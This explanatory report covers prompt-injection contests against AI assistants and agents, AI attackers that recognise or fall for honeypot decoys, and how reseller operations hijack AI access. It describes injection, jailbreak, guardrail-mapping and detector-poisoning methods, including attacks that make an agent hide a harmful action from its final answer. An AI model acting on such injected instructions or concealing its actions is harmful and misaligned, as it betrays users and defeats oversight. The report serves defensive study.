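Around 180,000 submissions reached the assistant without a detector flagging them, and 4% of these made it call the tool, compared with 19% of the 183,000 that a detector flagged. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the goal of the attack. This is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the trade-off because the undetected group includes emails that were not attacks, which participants sent to see how the defences reacted. It also includes every attempt against spotlighting, which flags nothing and seems to have confused Phi-3 so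 much that almost no attack worked when there were ten emails.

### Testing detectors on the recorded emails

Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the detectors on all 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call the tool. The LLM judge caught 99.4% of them, TaskTracker caught between 76% and 95% depending on the model it used, and the original version of Prompt Shield caught 60%.

The judge looks weaker when attackers can keep trying. In the budget scenario with GPT-4o-mini, 32% of the teams that attempted to beat the judge eventually did, and 17% beat all the defences together. Most of the replayed attacks were aimed at other defences, whereas these teams were targeting the judge. Teams that beat it still needed an average of 506 attempts beforehand, compared with 89 for the classifier, although a few very persistent teams raised both averages.

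The ranking changes again when false alarms are counted. On 1,000 real business emails from Enron, the judge flagged 5%, Prompt Shield flagged none, and all the detectors combined flagged 10%. If one email in 1,000 were an attack, the judge would flag about 50 harmless emails for each attack it caught. Prompt Shield misses many more attacks, but a company could leave it running without annoying its employees.

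For the second phase, the organisers added a blocklist built from the recorded attacks. They used a language model to paraphrase sentences from those attacks, then used the paraphrases to set how similar a new sentence had to be to a listed one before the system blocked it. No team beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini in that phase. The organisers had also updated the detectors and the assistant's instructions, so the blocklist's separate effect is unknown.

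The attacks also changed between phases. The original Prompt Shield caught only 42% of the second-phase attacks, so a company relying on its first-phase score would have been overconfident. A detector trained on this dataset could also get a misleadingly high test score, because each team sent many near-copies of its own emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend keeping each team's emails entirely in either the training data or the test data.

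### Gray Swan's agent contests

The security company Gray Swan held a much larger contest in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with an agent, its rules and simulated tools. In one, an agent worked as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and participants had to obtain the records of someone other than the current user. In another, they had to make a sales agent charge at least ten times the legal maximum for insulin.

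Participants could type an attack into the chat or hide it in data that a tool returned. Hidden attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and typed ones in 5.7%, for an overall rate of 12.7%. A session may include several attempts, and the rate per attempt was lower, at 3.4%, with about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. The reported "100% policy violation rate" means that participants got every model to violate a policy at least once on every task, not that every attack worked.

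*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor contest that allowed only hidden attacks. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The tool-using agents received tool results from either a language model or a set of prepared responses. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. In one example, a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked the agent's action, and a judge model checked its final answer.

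| | LLMail-Inject | Agent contest of 2025 | Successor, published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 839 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 3,000 (first phase) | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models attacked | 2 | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 4 | 44 | 41 |
| Attacks published | All | A few examples | 95 |

In the successor contest, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked for the providers' usual filters to be turned off.

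However, a model with a low attack success rate per attempt can be vulnerable to a persistent attacker. In about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. An attacker who could choose among those 37 would need only one of the 13.

### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to test whether attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks from the 2025 contest showed the same pattern and also transferred well between models from the same developer. Attacks that succeed against a strong model are therefore useful for testing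 weaker ones, but a detector or model that stops attacks collected on a weak model may still fail against stronger attacks.

Attacks often failed when rerun on the same model they had originally worked on, because a model can respond differently to the same text. On the Claude and GPT models, about half or more of the reruns succeeded. A transfer rate of 44% is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

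The prizes probably encouraged reusable attacks. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, half of the $171,800 prize money went to the participants who broke the most combinations of model and task, and a second success on the same combination earned nothing, so a reusable attack was worth far more than one that worked on a single model. In the successor contest, one template that presents the conversation as a simulation worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 versions of it came from one participant, so they don't show how many attackers would think of it.

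### Published and withheld attacks

According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the contest aimed to improve defences and make these attacks better known. The organisers published every submission, with labels showing which conditions it had met, so others can now test models that did not exist at the time. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks, 32% worked on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, which had let through fewer than 5% in older tests. GPT-5 followed 22.8% of them even with its reasoning set to high.

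Attackers can also use the data. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks into 12 types and write 500 new attacks. Ninety of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten worked on GPT-5.2, without refinement.

Gray Swan publishes much less. It kept the 4,700 attacks selected from the 2025 contest for a private leaderboard, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. It released the successor contest's test software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while AISI and CAISI received everything. Restricting access limits misuse, but the public attacks are among the least useful for testing a detector that protects a strong model. Researchers who want a harder test have to ask Gray Swan to run it.

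The contests also feed the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models that Gray Swan (2026) launched in December. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives the probability of compromise across 15 injection attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Consent to recording does not determine how the organiser may use the attacks. Microsoft's rules allowed it to publish entries and use them for any purpose, including commercial ones. Gray Swan told participants in 2025 that it did not train its defences on their attacks. However, Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company uses data from its contest website to train Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter that it sells. The data may come from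 other contests, or the policy may have changed, but participants would need to know which explanation is correct.

### Contest data and field data

Contests have produced far more examples of prompt injection than decoys such as Wiz's, whose logs lacked the prompts. A contest also records whether each attack worked and which defence was in place, so researchers can compare defences under the same rules. These records are much better material for building a detector than a decoy's log.

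Contest data is worse evidence of what criminals do. The security company Pangea held a contest in March 2025 with over 800 participants and nearly 330,000 attempts. The results show what volunteers tried in three virtual rooms that Pangea had designed, although its chief executive says in BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025) that they show "real-world tactics attackers are using against AI applications today". One of Gray Swan's participants, a security engineer at a games company, told Forbes that he began for fun, and he earned $10,000 in almost a year. No contest would have revealed that the intruders on Wiz's decoys wanted keys and computing power, because contest organisers choose the goal.

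Participants also risk nothing when they fail. They can send hundreds of versions of an email to the same assistant, whereas a criminal who did so might alert the victim or lose an account. But a criminal who expects to steal millions can put much more effort into an attack than someone competing for LLMail-Inject's top prize of $4,000. The contest's success rates could therefore be higher or lower than those against a real target.

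Scoring affects which attacks people attempt. In LLMail-Inject, each team that solved a version of the task reduced that version's points by 15% for everyone. After ten teams had solved it, a version was worth about 20% of its original points (0.85^10). This gave teams good reason to move on to versions that few others could solve, which lowers the overall success rate and fills the dataset with attempts on the hardest defences. Abdelnabi and colleagues partly correct for this by counting the share of teams that succeeded instead of the share of attempts.

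Both contests banned automated attacks, but LLMail-Inject accepted entries through a programming interface, so the organisers cannot be certain that people wrote all of them. A detector trained only on contest data might recognise a cleverly worded email, but its training data would include few of the repetitive, scripted requests that filled the decoys' logs. Contest data also cannot show how common attacks are, since almost all participants are attackers. Standalone decoys also lack traffic from honest users, but they do record which attacks occur without being solicited.

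Gray Swan is trying to make its targets more realistic. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often on coding agents (2.5%) than on tool-using agents (4.8%), possibly because they had built the coding scenarios from real sessions. They planned to use more real sessions and real tools in later rounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes IPI Black, a three-week contest in which participants attack the harnesses that companies use in their actual products. This should better show how well those products resist attacks, though the participants will still be people who signed up to win a prize.

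## How decoys are recognised and what they can leak

Participants in an attack contest know that the target is staged, but an attacker who finds a decoy has to work this out. Attackers who do can leave, give the defender false information, or use the decoy to learn about the production system it imitates.

### Signs that give a decoy away

Fixed replies are the easiest sign to spot. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) describe attacking agents that recognised decoys without guidance, for instance because a login service accepted nonsense usernames or a device gave the same answer whatever they sent. Well-known decoy programs are especially easy to recognise, since anyone can study their code. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet scan that identified 7,605 decoys with a single packet each. More than a quarter of them had not been updated for at least 31 months.

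Odd timing is harder to correct because a decoy can respond too quickly as well as too slowly. In another study they cite, researchers distinguished fake industrial controllers from real ones only by their response times to a basic network test.

A third giveaway is tools that don't have their expected effects. Limits on outbound traffic make downloads and callbacks fail, and a simulated machine may contradict what it showed earlier. *ReconPotBench* (2026) tests simulated machines with fixed three-round sequences of commands that an intruder might use to explore a Linux system. Language models gave more realistic output than Cowrie, the scripted decoy that Palisade used, but their output became less realistic as the sequence went on, and details often didn't match between rounds. A decoy that passes a test of single commands may therefore fail in a real session.

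The easiest countermeasure is to change the default settings. Bridges and colleagues found in experiments that new welcome messages, files and network services made Cowrie significantly harder to recognise. The operator has to choose different settings for each decoy, or the new ones become a recognisable pattern too. A ledger like AgentSnare's reduces contradictions but requires more software, and AgentSnare's has had only one small test. It is hard to tell which design is the most convincing because developers of model-driven decoys have no common way to evaluate them, as Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Honeyval*.

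### Tests that identify a model

A decoy can also give itself away by answering like the wrong model. Researchers have developed tests for this so that customers can check whether a provider has secretly replaced an expensive model with a cheaper one. An attacker could use the same tests to look for a quarantine model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, describe three approaches:

- Some tests send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, then check whether both sets of answers could come from the same source.
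- Others ask questions that models answer in characteristic ways. Near the limit of its knowledge, for example, a model tends to repeat the same wrong answers.
- *AgentProv* (2026) gives the model several tools that do the same job and records which ones it chooses.

One answer is rarely enough, because a model can answer the same prompt in many ways. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, combines about 200 answers. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

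z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An answer is surprising if it contains words to which the model gives a low probability. The test first adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A different temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The test then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the total with the usual number for honest services.

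The table shows how often this worked when a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests meant for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

| Substitute | Tests that detected it |
|---|---|
| The previous release, Qwen3.6-27B | 33% or 42%, depending on who ran it |
| A related model with a different internal design | 73% |
| A smaller related model | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% |

The requests for a test cost less than $0.16, and the computing takes a few minutes. But the test needs a copy of the claimed model, so it cannot check a closed model.

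Honest services can fail such tests too. Lu and colleagues tried six existing methods on services that did run Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations. Three methods flagged the service every time reasoning was switched off. Lu and colleagues' own method compares a service with every configuration the provider is allowed to use, which reduced false accusations for that model from 68.6% to 1.4%.

An attacker who finds a mismatch can't be sure of having found a decoy, because the company may just have changed a setting. HoneyRoute diverts only suspicious requests, so harmless test questions would mostly go to the production model and pass. An operator who diverts everything from an account loses this protection. The main countermeasure is to use a replica closely related to the production model, but Jin compared only the meaning of the two models' answers and did not run any of these tests on the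 replica.

### Why agents can recognise decoys and still take the bait

Cordeiro and colleagues built an automated attacker, Rouxii, and tested it with two sets of instructions. Both times it used the same tools against Cowrie and against Conpot and GasPot, two decoys that imitate industrial equipment. With the basic instructions, it received only the raw results. The other set also identified which details were known signs of a honeypot and gave a rule for classifying them.

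Using three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, Rouxii identified 189 of 1,008 decoys (19%) without the explanation and 979 (97%) with it. With the explanation, it also mistook a genuine login service for a honeypot less often, in 1 of 142 cases instead of 7. The telltale details appeared in nearly every run with or without the explanation, so the models that lacked it had the evidence but mostly failed to interpret it.

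The 97% result shows that models can apply a list of known signs to open-source decoys, but not that they would recognise a decoy nobody has described. The researchers also had no real industrial equipment to test, so they could not measure how often Rouxii would mistake such equipment for a decoy.

Results from Horizon3, which sells security products, seem to contradict this. Its *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises a study in which Prinos, Brush and Denton showed 21 models 174 invented snapshots of file listings, web traffic and similar data. The models marked which lines they would attack and which looked like traps. They chose to attack planted bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study. Even when a model had identified a trap in its reasoning, it marked the trap for attack 73% of the time.

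Both results can be true because Rouxii's 97% measures how a model classifies a target, while Horizon3's 78.5% measures what a model attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning but attacked 73% of the traps. With the explanation, Rouxii also recommended attacking 21% of the targets it had already called honeypots.

The conditions were also very different. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes that Horizon3's models answered one fixed prompt in a single turn, without tools or memory. Marking bait had no consequences for them, whereas a real attacker might lose access. hrbrmstr also cites a study by the security company Tracebit in which AI attackers were much less successful after a warning that decoys might be present. Nobody has yet explained why the warning made a difference in Tracebit's study while Horizon3's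 models attacked traps they had recognised.

Suspicion may also protect real systems. When Cordeiro and colleagues told Rouxii that honeypots were present, it dropped 40% of the targets it had chosen to attack with the explanation and 23% without it. These targets included real services.

Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, told Big Technology in an interview sponsored by Horizon3 that AI attackers click on decoys 92% of the time. In the study, 92% was the rate for the four most susceptible models. The average was lower, and the lowest rate was 61%. The rate fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for version 4.7 and 73% for version 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5, although Horizon3 argues that greater ability does not make models more resistant. Two product lines do not establish a trend, but defenders should not assume that newer models will be equally easy to fool.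 Antani acknowledges in The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy, and he recommends using other controls too.

Horizon3 also found that bait did not distract models from real weaknesses. The models identified 77.6% of these, compared with 44% for the human testers. Horizon3 therefore recommends using decoys to raise an alarm, not to keep attackers busy. AgentSnare's results suggest that decoys can do both, and Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), used loops and other traps to disrupt agents as well as detect them. Horizon3's test could not measure how well decoys keep attackers busy, because its models marked lines on a page and had no limit on time or tool calls to use up.

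### Copied prompts and tool descriptions

The easiest way to make a decoy behave like the production model is to give it the same system prompt and tool descriptions. An attacker who gets the decoy to reveal them then has the real ones. The prompt may describe internal procedures or list forbidden topics, and the tool descriptions contain the exact names and arguments an attacker needs for a prompt injection. They are also easier to extract from a decoy than from the production model, because the decoy's operator wants the conversation to continue and will not suspend the account after a few suspicious requests.

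The defender can instead write a separate prompt that produces similar behaviour without including internal details, and give the tools invented names. A canary phrase in the prompt would identify its source if the text appeared elsewhere. But the defender has to revise the decoy's prompt whenever the real one changes, and any difference in behaviour may expose the decoy. Jin's fidelity test did not measure what the replica's prompt revealed, or how much less faithful the replica would be with a rewritten prompt.

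### A replica worth copying

The more closely a replica resembles the production model, the more its answers help someone who wants to copy that model. Choosing a less similar model can make the decoy easier to detect. A decoy based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would reveal little about Qwen3.8-27B, but in the identification tests API-TAIL detected that substitution every time at the 10% rate. The previous release of Qwen was much harder to detect, but it has more in common with the model the defender wants to protect.

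In a more extreme example, Lu and colleagues tested a compressed version of Qwen3.5-27B, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, and two slightly modified versions. All three behaved more like the standard model than some honest services with different settings did. A simple test that allowed enough difference to accept those honest services detected none of the three. The researchers' full method, which combines several kinds of evidence, detected them all. A compressed copy would therefore be hard for most tests to detect, but an attacker could collect answers from it that are nearly as useful as the original model's.

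Limiting each diverted account to 100 answers would help with both problems, since API-TAIL needs about 200 answers and Dai and Dong's attacker trained its copy on 500. However, an attacker could open more accounts. The limit would also interrupt some honest users and cut short the traces that the defender wants. None of the quarantine-model tests described by Jin included such a limit.

Defenders can also mark a copied model or make it worse, as HoneypotNet and Knowledge Trap do, but a simpler choice is to keep suspected extraction requests away from a faithful replica. HoneyRoute's separate scores would let its operator slow down or refuse those requests and keep the replica for jailbreaks, but the operator would lose most of the evidence about people trying to copy the model.

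### Working out the detector's threshold

A service's answers can also reveal which requests its detector flags as suspicious. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes an attacker who sends many prompts to a protected model and uses the responses to train an imitation of its guardrail, the filter that determines what gets blocked. The attacker can then use the imitation to prepare new attacks without alerting the defender.

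A quarantine model hides the boundary that an open refusal would reveal, but only while the attacker cannot tell its answers from the production model's. HoneyRoute's selective bait makes the two easier to tell apart, because a fake credential usually appears only when a request scores at least 0.7. An attacker who recognises the credential as fake learns that the request probably scored high, as well as that a decoy answered it.

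One countermeasure is to keep clients on the decoy once the router has diverted them, so that they can observe the change only once per account. Roh and colleagues' router does this, but anyone it diverts by mistake also stays on the decoy. Another countermeasure is to vary the threshold randomly, so that the same request does not always go to the same model. This would make the boundary harder to locate, but it would also divert more honest users and let through some attacks that the usual threshold would catch.

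There is little evidence that either method works for this purpose. Roh and colleagues tested permanent diversion against attackers who wanted to break into an application, not ones trying to map the router's rules. Jin gave a simulated attacker the router's score directly. This is a demanding test of whether attacks can evade the router, but it does not measure how much an attacker can learn from the answers.

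### Sabotaged decoys

Cordeiro and colleagues also gave Rouxii ready-made methods for attacking the decoys it recognised. When given the explanation of honeypot signs, it chose to attack in 99% of cases. About two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. One method stopped Conpot from answering but left its network ports apparently open and no record in its log, so an operator could assume that Conpot was working but had no visitors. Another changed the name that GasPot displayed to later visitors, so their traces would include responses to an earlier attacker's text.

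The operator can detect a frozen decoy by regularly sending it an ordinary request and checking the answer, not just whether the port is open. Rebuilding the decoy after each visitor, as is usual, would undo the change to GasPot. Both measures take little effort for a simple decoy, though frequent rebuilding may look suspicious to a returning visitor. Restarting Conpot restored it in the researchers' tests, but they did not test regular checks or rebuilding as defences.

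Isolation can fail even without a deliberate attack on the decoy. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach three real organisations.

### Poisoning a detector through its traces

Attackers can mislead a detector that is trained on a decoy's traces, because they write part of the training text. For example, an attacker could mention a popular product in hundreds of obviously malicious requests. The router diverts them to the decoy, the operator labels them as attacks, and the next version of the detector learns to treat the product's name as a warning sign. Honest customers who mention the product are then sent to the decoy too. If enough of them complain, the operator may raise the detection threshold or turn the detector off.

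Attackers could also make the detector miss more attacks. If the operator treats everything that reached the production model as harmless, an attacker can send messages that resemble a planned attack but score just below the detector's threshold. The next version of the detector may then learn to accept such messages. Small training sets make both kinds of poisoning easier. Jin trained the extra head that corrects false alarms on 77 examples, so 20 planted ones would have made up about a fifth of the enlarged set.

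The labels can be wrong even when the traces are genuine. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to lie, the agents usually gave a false model name, so a detector trained on those names would learn to associate an attack with the wrong model. If a language model labels the traces, an attacker can also hide instructions in them telling it to label an attack harmless. Elzer and colleagues describe HIVE-AI, a set of decoys with a log-analysis system designed to resist such instructions. The decoys collected 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses over 20 days, mainly to test that system. Giving the labelling model no tools would limit the damage if an instruction got through, but would not prevent a wrong label.

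Several checks could make poisoning harder:

- The operator can limit how many training examples come from one account, address or apparent campaign. This costs some useful data, and an attacker with many accounts can get around it.
- A person can review samples of both diverted and ordinary requests, which is slow and exposes the reviewer to private conversations.
- Before releasing a new version, the operator can test it on examples that attackers had no chance to influence, and keep the old version in case something goes wrong. These examples need regular replacement as honest use changes.

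HoneyRoute includes an automatic test that blocks a new version if it performs worse than set limits. Jin ran it on three daily versions but did not try to poison any of them. The test should detect a general loss of accuracy, but it would miss the product-name attack unless its harmless examples mentioned the product. The operator could look for words that have suddenly become strong signs of an attack and add harmless messages containing them to the test.

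## Bizarre Bazaar and the path from traces to detection and abuse reports

Recording an attack helps protect people only if someone uses the trace to write a detection rule or to get a server, key or account shut down. In January 2026, Pillar Security, a vendor of AI security products, publicly claimed that an operator called "Hecker" ran a business that resold hijacked AI access, and it used a decoy's records to support the claim.

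### What Pillar's decoy recorded

The decoy imitated common mistakes in setting up AI services, such as an Ollama server without a password, and recorded 35,000 sessions in about 40 days. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a supply chain with three stages:

- A scanner searches the internet for exposed AI servers.
- A validator tries placeholder keys of the kind found in example code, asks which models are available and judges the quality of their answers.
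- A resale site sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

The decoy could record only the scans and tests. The evidence about sales came from the site itself, its advertisements and its domain records. Cohen and Fogel describe no case in which the site sold access to their decoy. They could have checked for this by buying a little access and seeing whether their request reached the decoy, although paying a suspected criminal raises legal problems.

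The validator and the resale site used the same block of 256 network addresses at a host in the Netherlands. This suggests a connection, but hosts often rent the addresses in one block to many customers. Cohen and Fogel also found that the tests followed public scans by two to eight hours on average, and concluded that the operation watched scan results or ran its own scanner. The delay is weak evidence for this unless we know how often scanners visited. If one came every ten hours, a visitor who ignored the scans would still arrive five hours after the latest one on average.

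It is also unclear how many of the 35,000 sessions belonged to this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers. In the longer version of their report, Cohen and Fogel say they have not confirmed any connection between the two, but later call the visitors "three coordinated threat actors". SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* attributes all the sessions to the resale operation. Pillar's average of 972 attacks a day is also inconsistent with its total, since 35,000 sessions over 40 days would be 875 a day.

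### The evidence against "Hecker"

The resale site's administration page displays the words "Hiii I'm Hecker", which is the most direct evidence for the name. This is fairly good evidence that someone using that nickname ran the site, though it does not show who that person is.

Cohen and Fogel also connect the site to another service, whose operators had been publicly accused by others of flooding competitors with traffic. The two sites have matching email-security records and use the same Cloudflare name servers, the machines browsers use to look up a site's address. Cloudflare assigns the same name servers to many customers, so that match is weak evidence of a connection. The email records would be stronger evidence if their contents were unusual.

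Cohen and Fogel include no reply from Hecker. They say the site was still operating when they published, and there seems to have been no public reply or reported takedown since.

Other security companies repeated the accusation within days. Wiz's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of cloud attacks, names Hecker as the actor and cites Pillar's post. It also lists data theft as an effect of the campaign, though Cohen and Fogel discuss data theft as a risk and give no example of it from their decoy. Someone who found the same name in several catalogues might think that several companies had confirmed it, but all of them relied on Pillar.

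### Where resellers get their access

Sysdig cites the operation as a sign that LLMjacking has become a business. But exposed servers can be only part of the supply, because an Ollama server usually runs open models that its owner has downloaded. To sell genuine access to closed models, such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic, a reseller needs API keys, a gateway that holds them, or a chatbot that will pass questions along to the model.

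*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation into token resellers who appear to operate mostly in China. They pool keys from various sources and lower their costs by abusing free trials, sending requests through unprotected customer-support bots, or sometimes paying with stolen credit cards. Many use one of two legitimate products: New API, a popular router template, or One API, the program it was developed from.

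Decoys can imitate an exposed server or a support bot, but they cannot reveal free-trial abuse or card fraud, which the model provider can see in its account and payment records. A study based only on decoys would therefore overstate the importance of exposed servers, even if its visitor count were accurate.

### From one trace to a detection rule

Suppose a client visits a fake gateway at 09:14. It tries three placeholder keys and then one that looks genuine, requests the list of models, and asks two of them to name themselves. The visit and all the figures that follow are invented.

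The operator records the exchange with the time and time zone, reports the genuine-looking key to its issuer, and redacts the trace before anyone analyses it.

Next, the operator sets aside visits from known researchers. Some scanning services publish the addresses they use, and a match with one of these is better evidence than a header that labels the client a researcher. The operator keeps these visits in a separate file, because attackers may use the published scan results to find the decoy.

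A program then groups similar traces and finds 180 visits that tried the same three placeholder keys in the same order. They came from 14 addresses over 11 days. The visitors probably used the same software, but they may have been unrelated people, as with GreyNoise's callback requests.

An analyst labels the group "testing for usable access". "LLMjacking" would be an overstatement, because nobody went on to use a model. The analyst also records their confidence in the label, so that people who copy it into another database don't mistake a guess about intent for a fact.

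The simplest rule would raise an alarm whenever a client tries any of the three placeholder keys. The decoy has no honest users, so the operator tests the rule on a month's records borrowed from a real gateway with 200,000 honest sessions. The rule flags 400 of them, mostly from developers who pasted in example code and forgot to change the key. A stricter rule requires all three keys and a request for the model list within ten minutes.

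| Rule | Honest sessions flagged | Later attack visits caught | Share of alarms that are real, with 20 attacks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any placeholder key | 400 of 200,000 | 57 of 60 | 5% |
| All three keys and a model list | 6 of 200,000 | 48 of 60 | 73% |

The test used 60 attack visits that happened after those used to write the rule, to limit the near-copy problem seen in the LLMail-Inject data. The stricter rule misses more attacks but raises few enough alarms for a person to investigate each one.

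Finally, the operator sets the 14 addresses to expire after a week and the rule after three months, unless new visits match them and the rule passes another test on ordinary traffic. This process is slower than HoneyRoute's automatic retraining, but it gives an analyst several chances to catch a mistake.

### How long indicators last

An indicator is a detail defenders can search for, such as an address or a sequence of actions. The most specific indicators are usually the easiest for an attacker to change.

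| Indicator | What makes it stop working | Who else it could match |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The attacker rents another | The next customer at that address |
| Stolen key | The issuer cancels it | The key's owner |
| Tool names and agent instructions | Someone edits or updates the software | Testers who use the same software |
| Sequence of actions | The attacker changes the method | Honest users with similar needs |

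The fingerprint of a cancelled key can still connect old traces. A tool list such as HexStrike's may remain recognisable for months if attackers use the standard version, but they can rename the tools in minutes.

Detection rules based on behaviour should stay useful longest because the behaviour depends on what the attacker needs. A reseller has to find out which model is answering before selling access to it, however the test question is worded. But a developer comparing models does the same thing, so these rules need more testing on ordinary traffic than rules based on a stolen key.

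Cohen and Fogel recommend both kinds of indicator. They suggest alarms for placeholder keys and for requests from one address to several kinds of AI software. They also advise defenders to block the resale site's entire range of 256 addresses and, for the separate MCP campaign, all the ranges of one network operator. Blocking the operator would stop an attacker from moving to the next address, but it could also cut off honest customers. A company whose AI gateway serves only its own staff could accept that risk more easily than a public service.

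### Who can act on a report

| Recipient | What it can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Suspend a server | Address, exact time and time zone, and a log of the abuse |
| Model provider | Cancel keys and close accounts | The key or account name, where it appeared and when |
| Software maintainer | Fix a flaw | Affected version and steps to reproduce the attack |
| National response team | Warn the owners of affected systems | Reliable evidence of an attack and advice on what to do |
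| Police | Identify and arrest suspects | Evidence of a crime, identifiable victims and unaltered records |

A hosting company needs the exact time because it may since have given the address to another customer. Some hosts ignore complaints. Cohen and Fogel describe the resale site's host as "bulletproof", meaning that it tolerates abuse, and say it had thousands of abuse reports against it. One more report would probably achieve little, but the reseller also depended on Discord, Telegram and PayPal, which could close the reseller's accounts without the host's help.

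Model providers can act fastest when a trace contains a stolen key. They can also search their own records for other uses of the key, which may lead to the reseller's remaining accounts. They can do nothing about an exposed Ollama server running an open model, because no provider's key is involved. The server's owner has to add a password, and a national response team may be better able than a decoy operator to find and warn them.

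An operator who finds a new flaw should report it to the maintainer before the public learns of it, so that a fix is ready. Police may need the original trace, including details that the operator would normally delete within days. An operator who intends to report a crime therefore has to store that trace separately and record who has had access to it.

### STIX and MITRE ATLAS

Security companies commonly exchange indicators in STIX, a standard format that programs can read. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to search for and the date it becomes valid. The sender can add an end date and a confidence score, and can later revoke the indicator. Programs usually fetch the records through a companion protocol called TAXII. Wiz, for example, offers a STIX version of the attack catalogue that includes Bizarre Bazaar.

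The end date is optional, however, and the standard cannot force a recipient to delete anything. If a customer's firewall copies an address into its own permanent list, a later correction may never reach that list.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques used against AI systems. Cohen and Fogel match their findings to seven ATLAS techniques, including scanning, prompt injection and "cost harvesting", which means running up the victim's computing bill. These labels help analysts compare reports that use different terms, but they don't provide the address or rule that a firewall needs to block an attack.

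In 2024, MITRE also started AI Incident Sharing, through which organisations submit accounts of attacks and participants receive anonymised versions. This could suit a decoy operator who wants to describe a technique without revealing where the decoy is. A hosting provider would need the details that anonymisation removes to shut down a particular server, so the operator can report those to the abuse contact listed in the public registration record for the server's IP address.

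### The LiteLLM flaw in the US catalogue

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw. The flaw must have an official CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and the owner of an affected system must have a clear remedy, such as an update.

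CISA counts failed attempts as evidence if the attacker meant to succeed, so attacks on honeypots count. Scanning, security research and published demonstrations do not. A trace of someone using a flaw to run malicious code on a decoy could therefore support a listing, but the thousands of harmless questions GreyNoise recorded could not. SecurityWeek quotes CISA as saying it buys threat data that include honeypot detections.

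On 8 June 2026, CISA listed CVE-2026-42271, the flaw in LiteLLM's connection test that attackers used on Wiz's decoys. MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, gives the date of the listing but not the evidence behind it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* found no public details of the attacks. Wiz published its findings two months after the listing and may have shared them with CISA earlier, but neither account credits a decoy.

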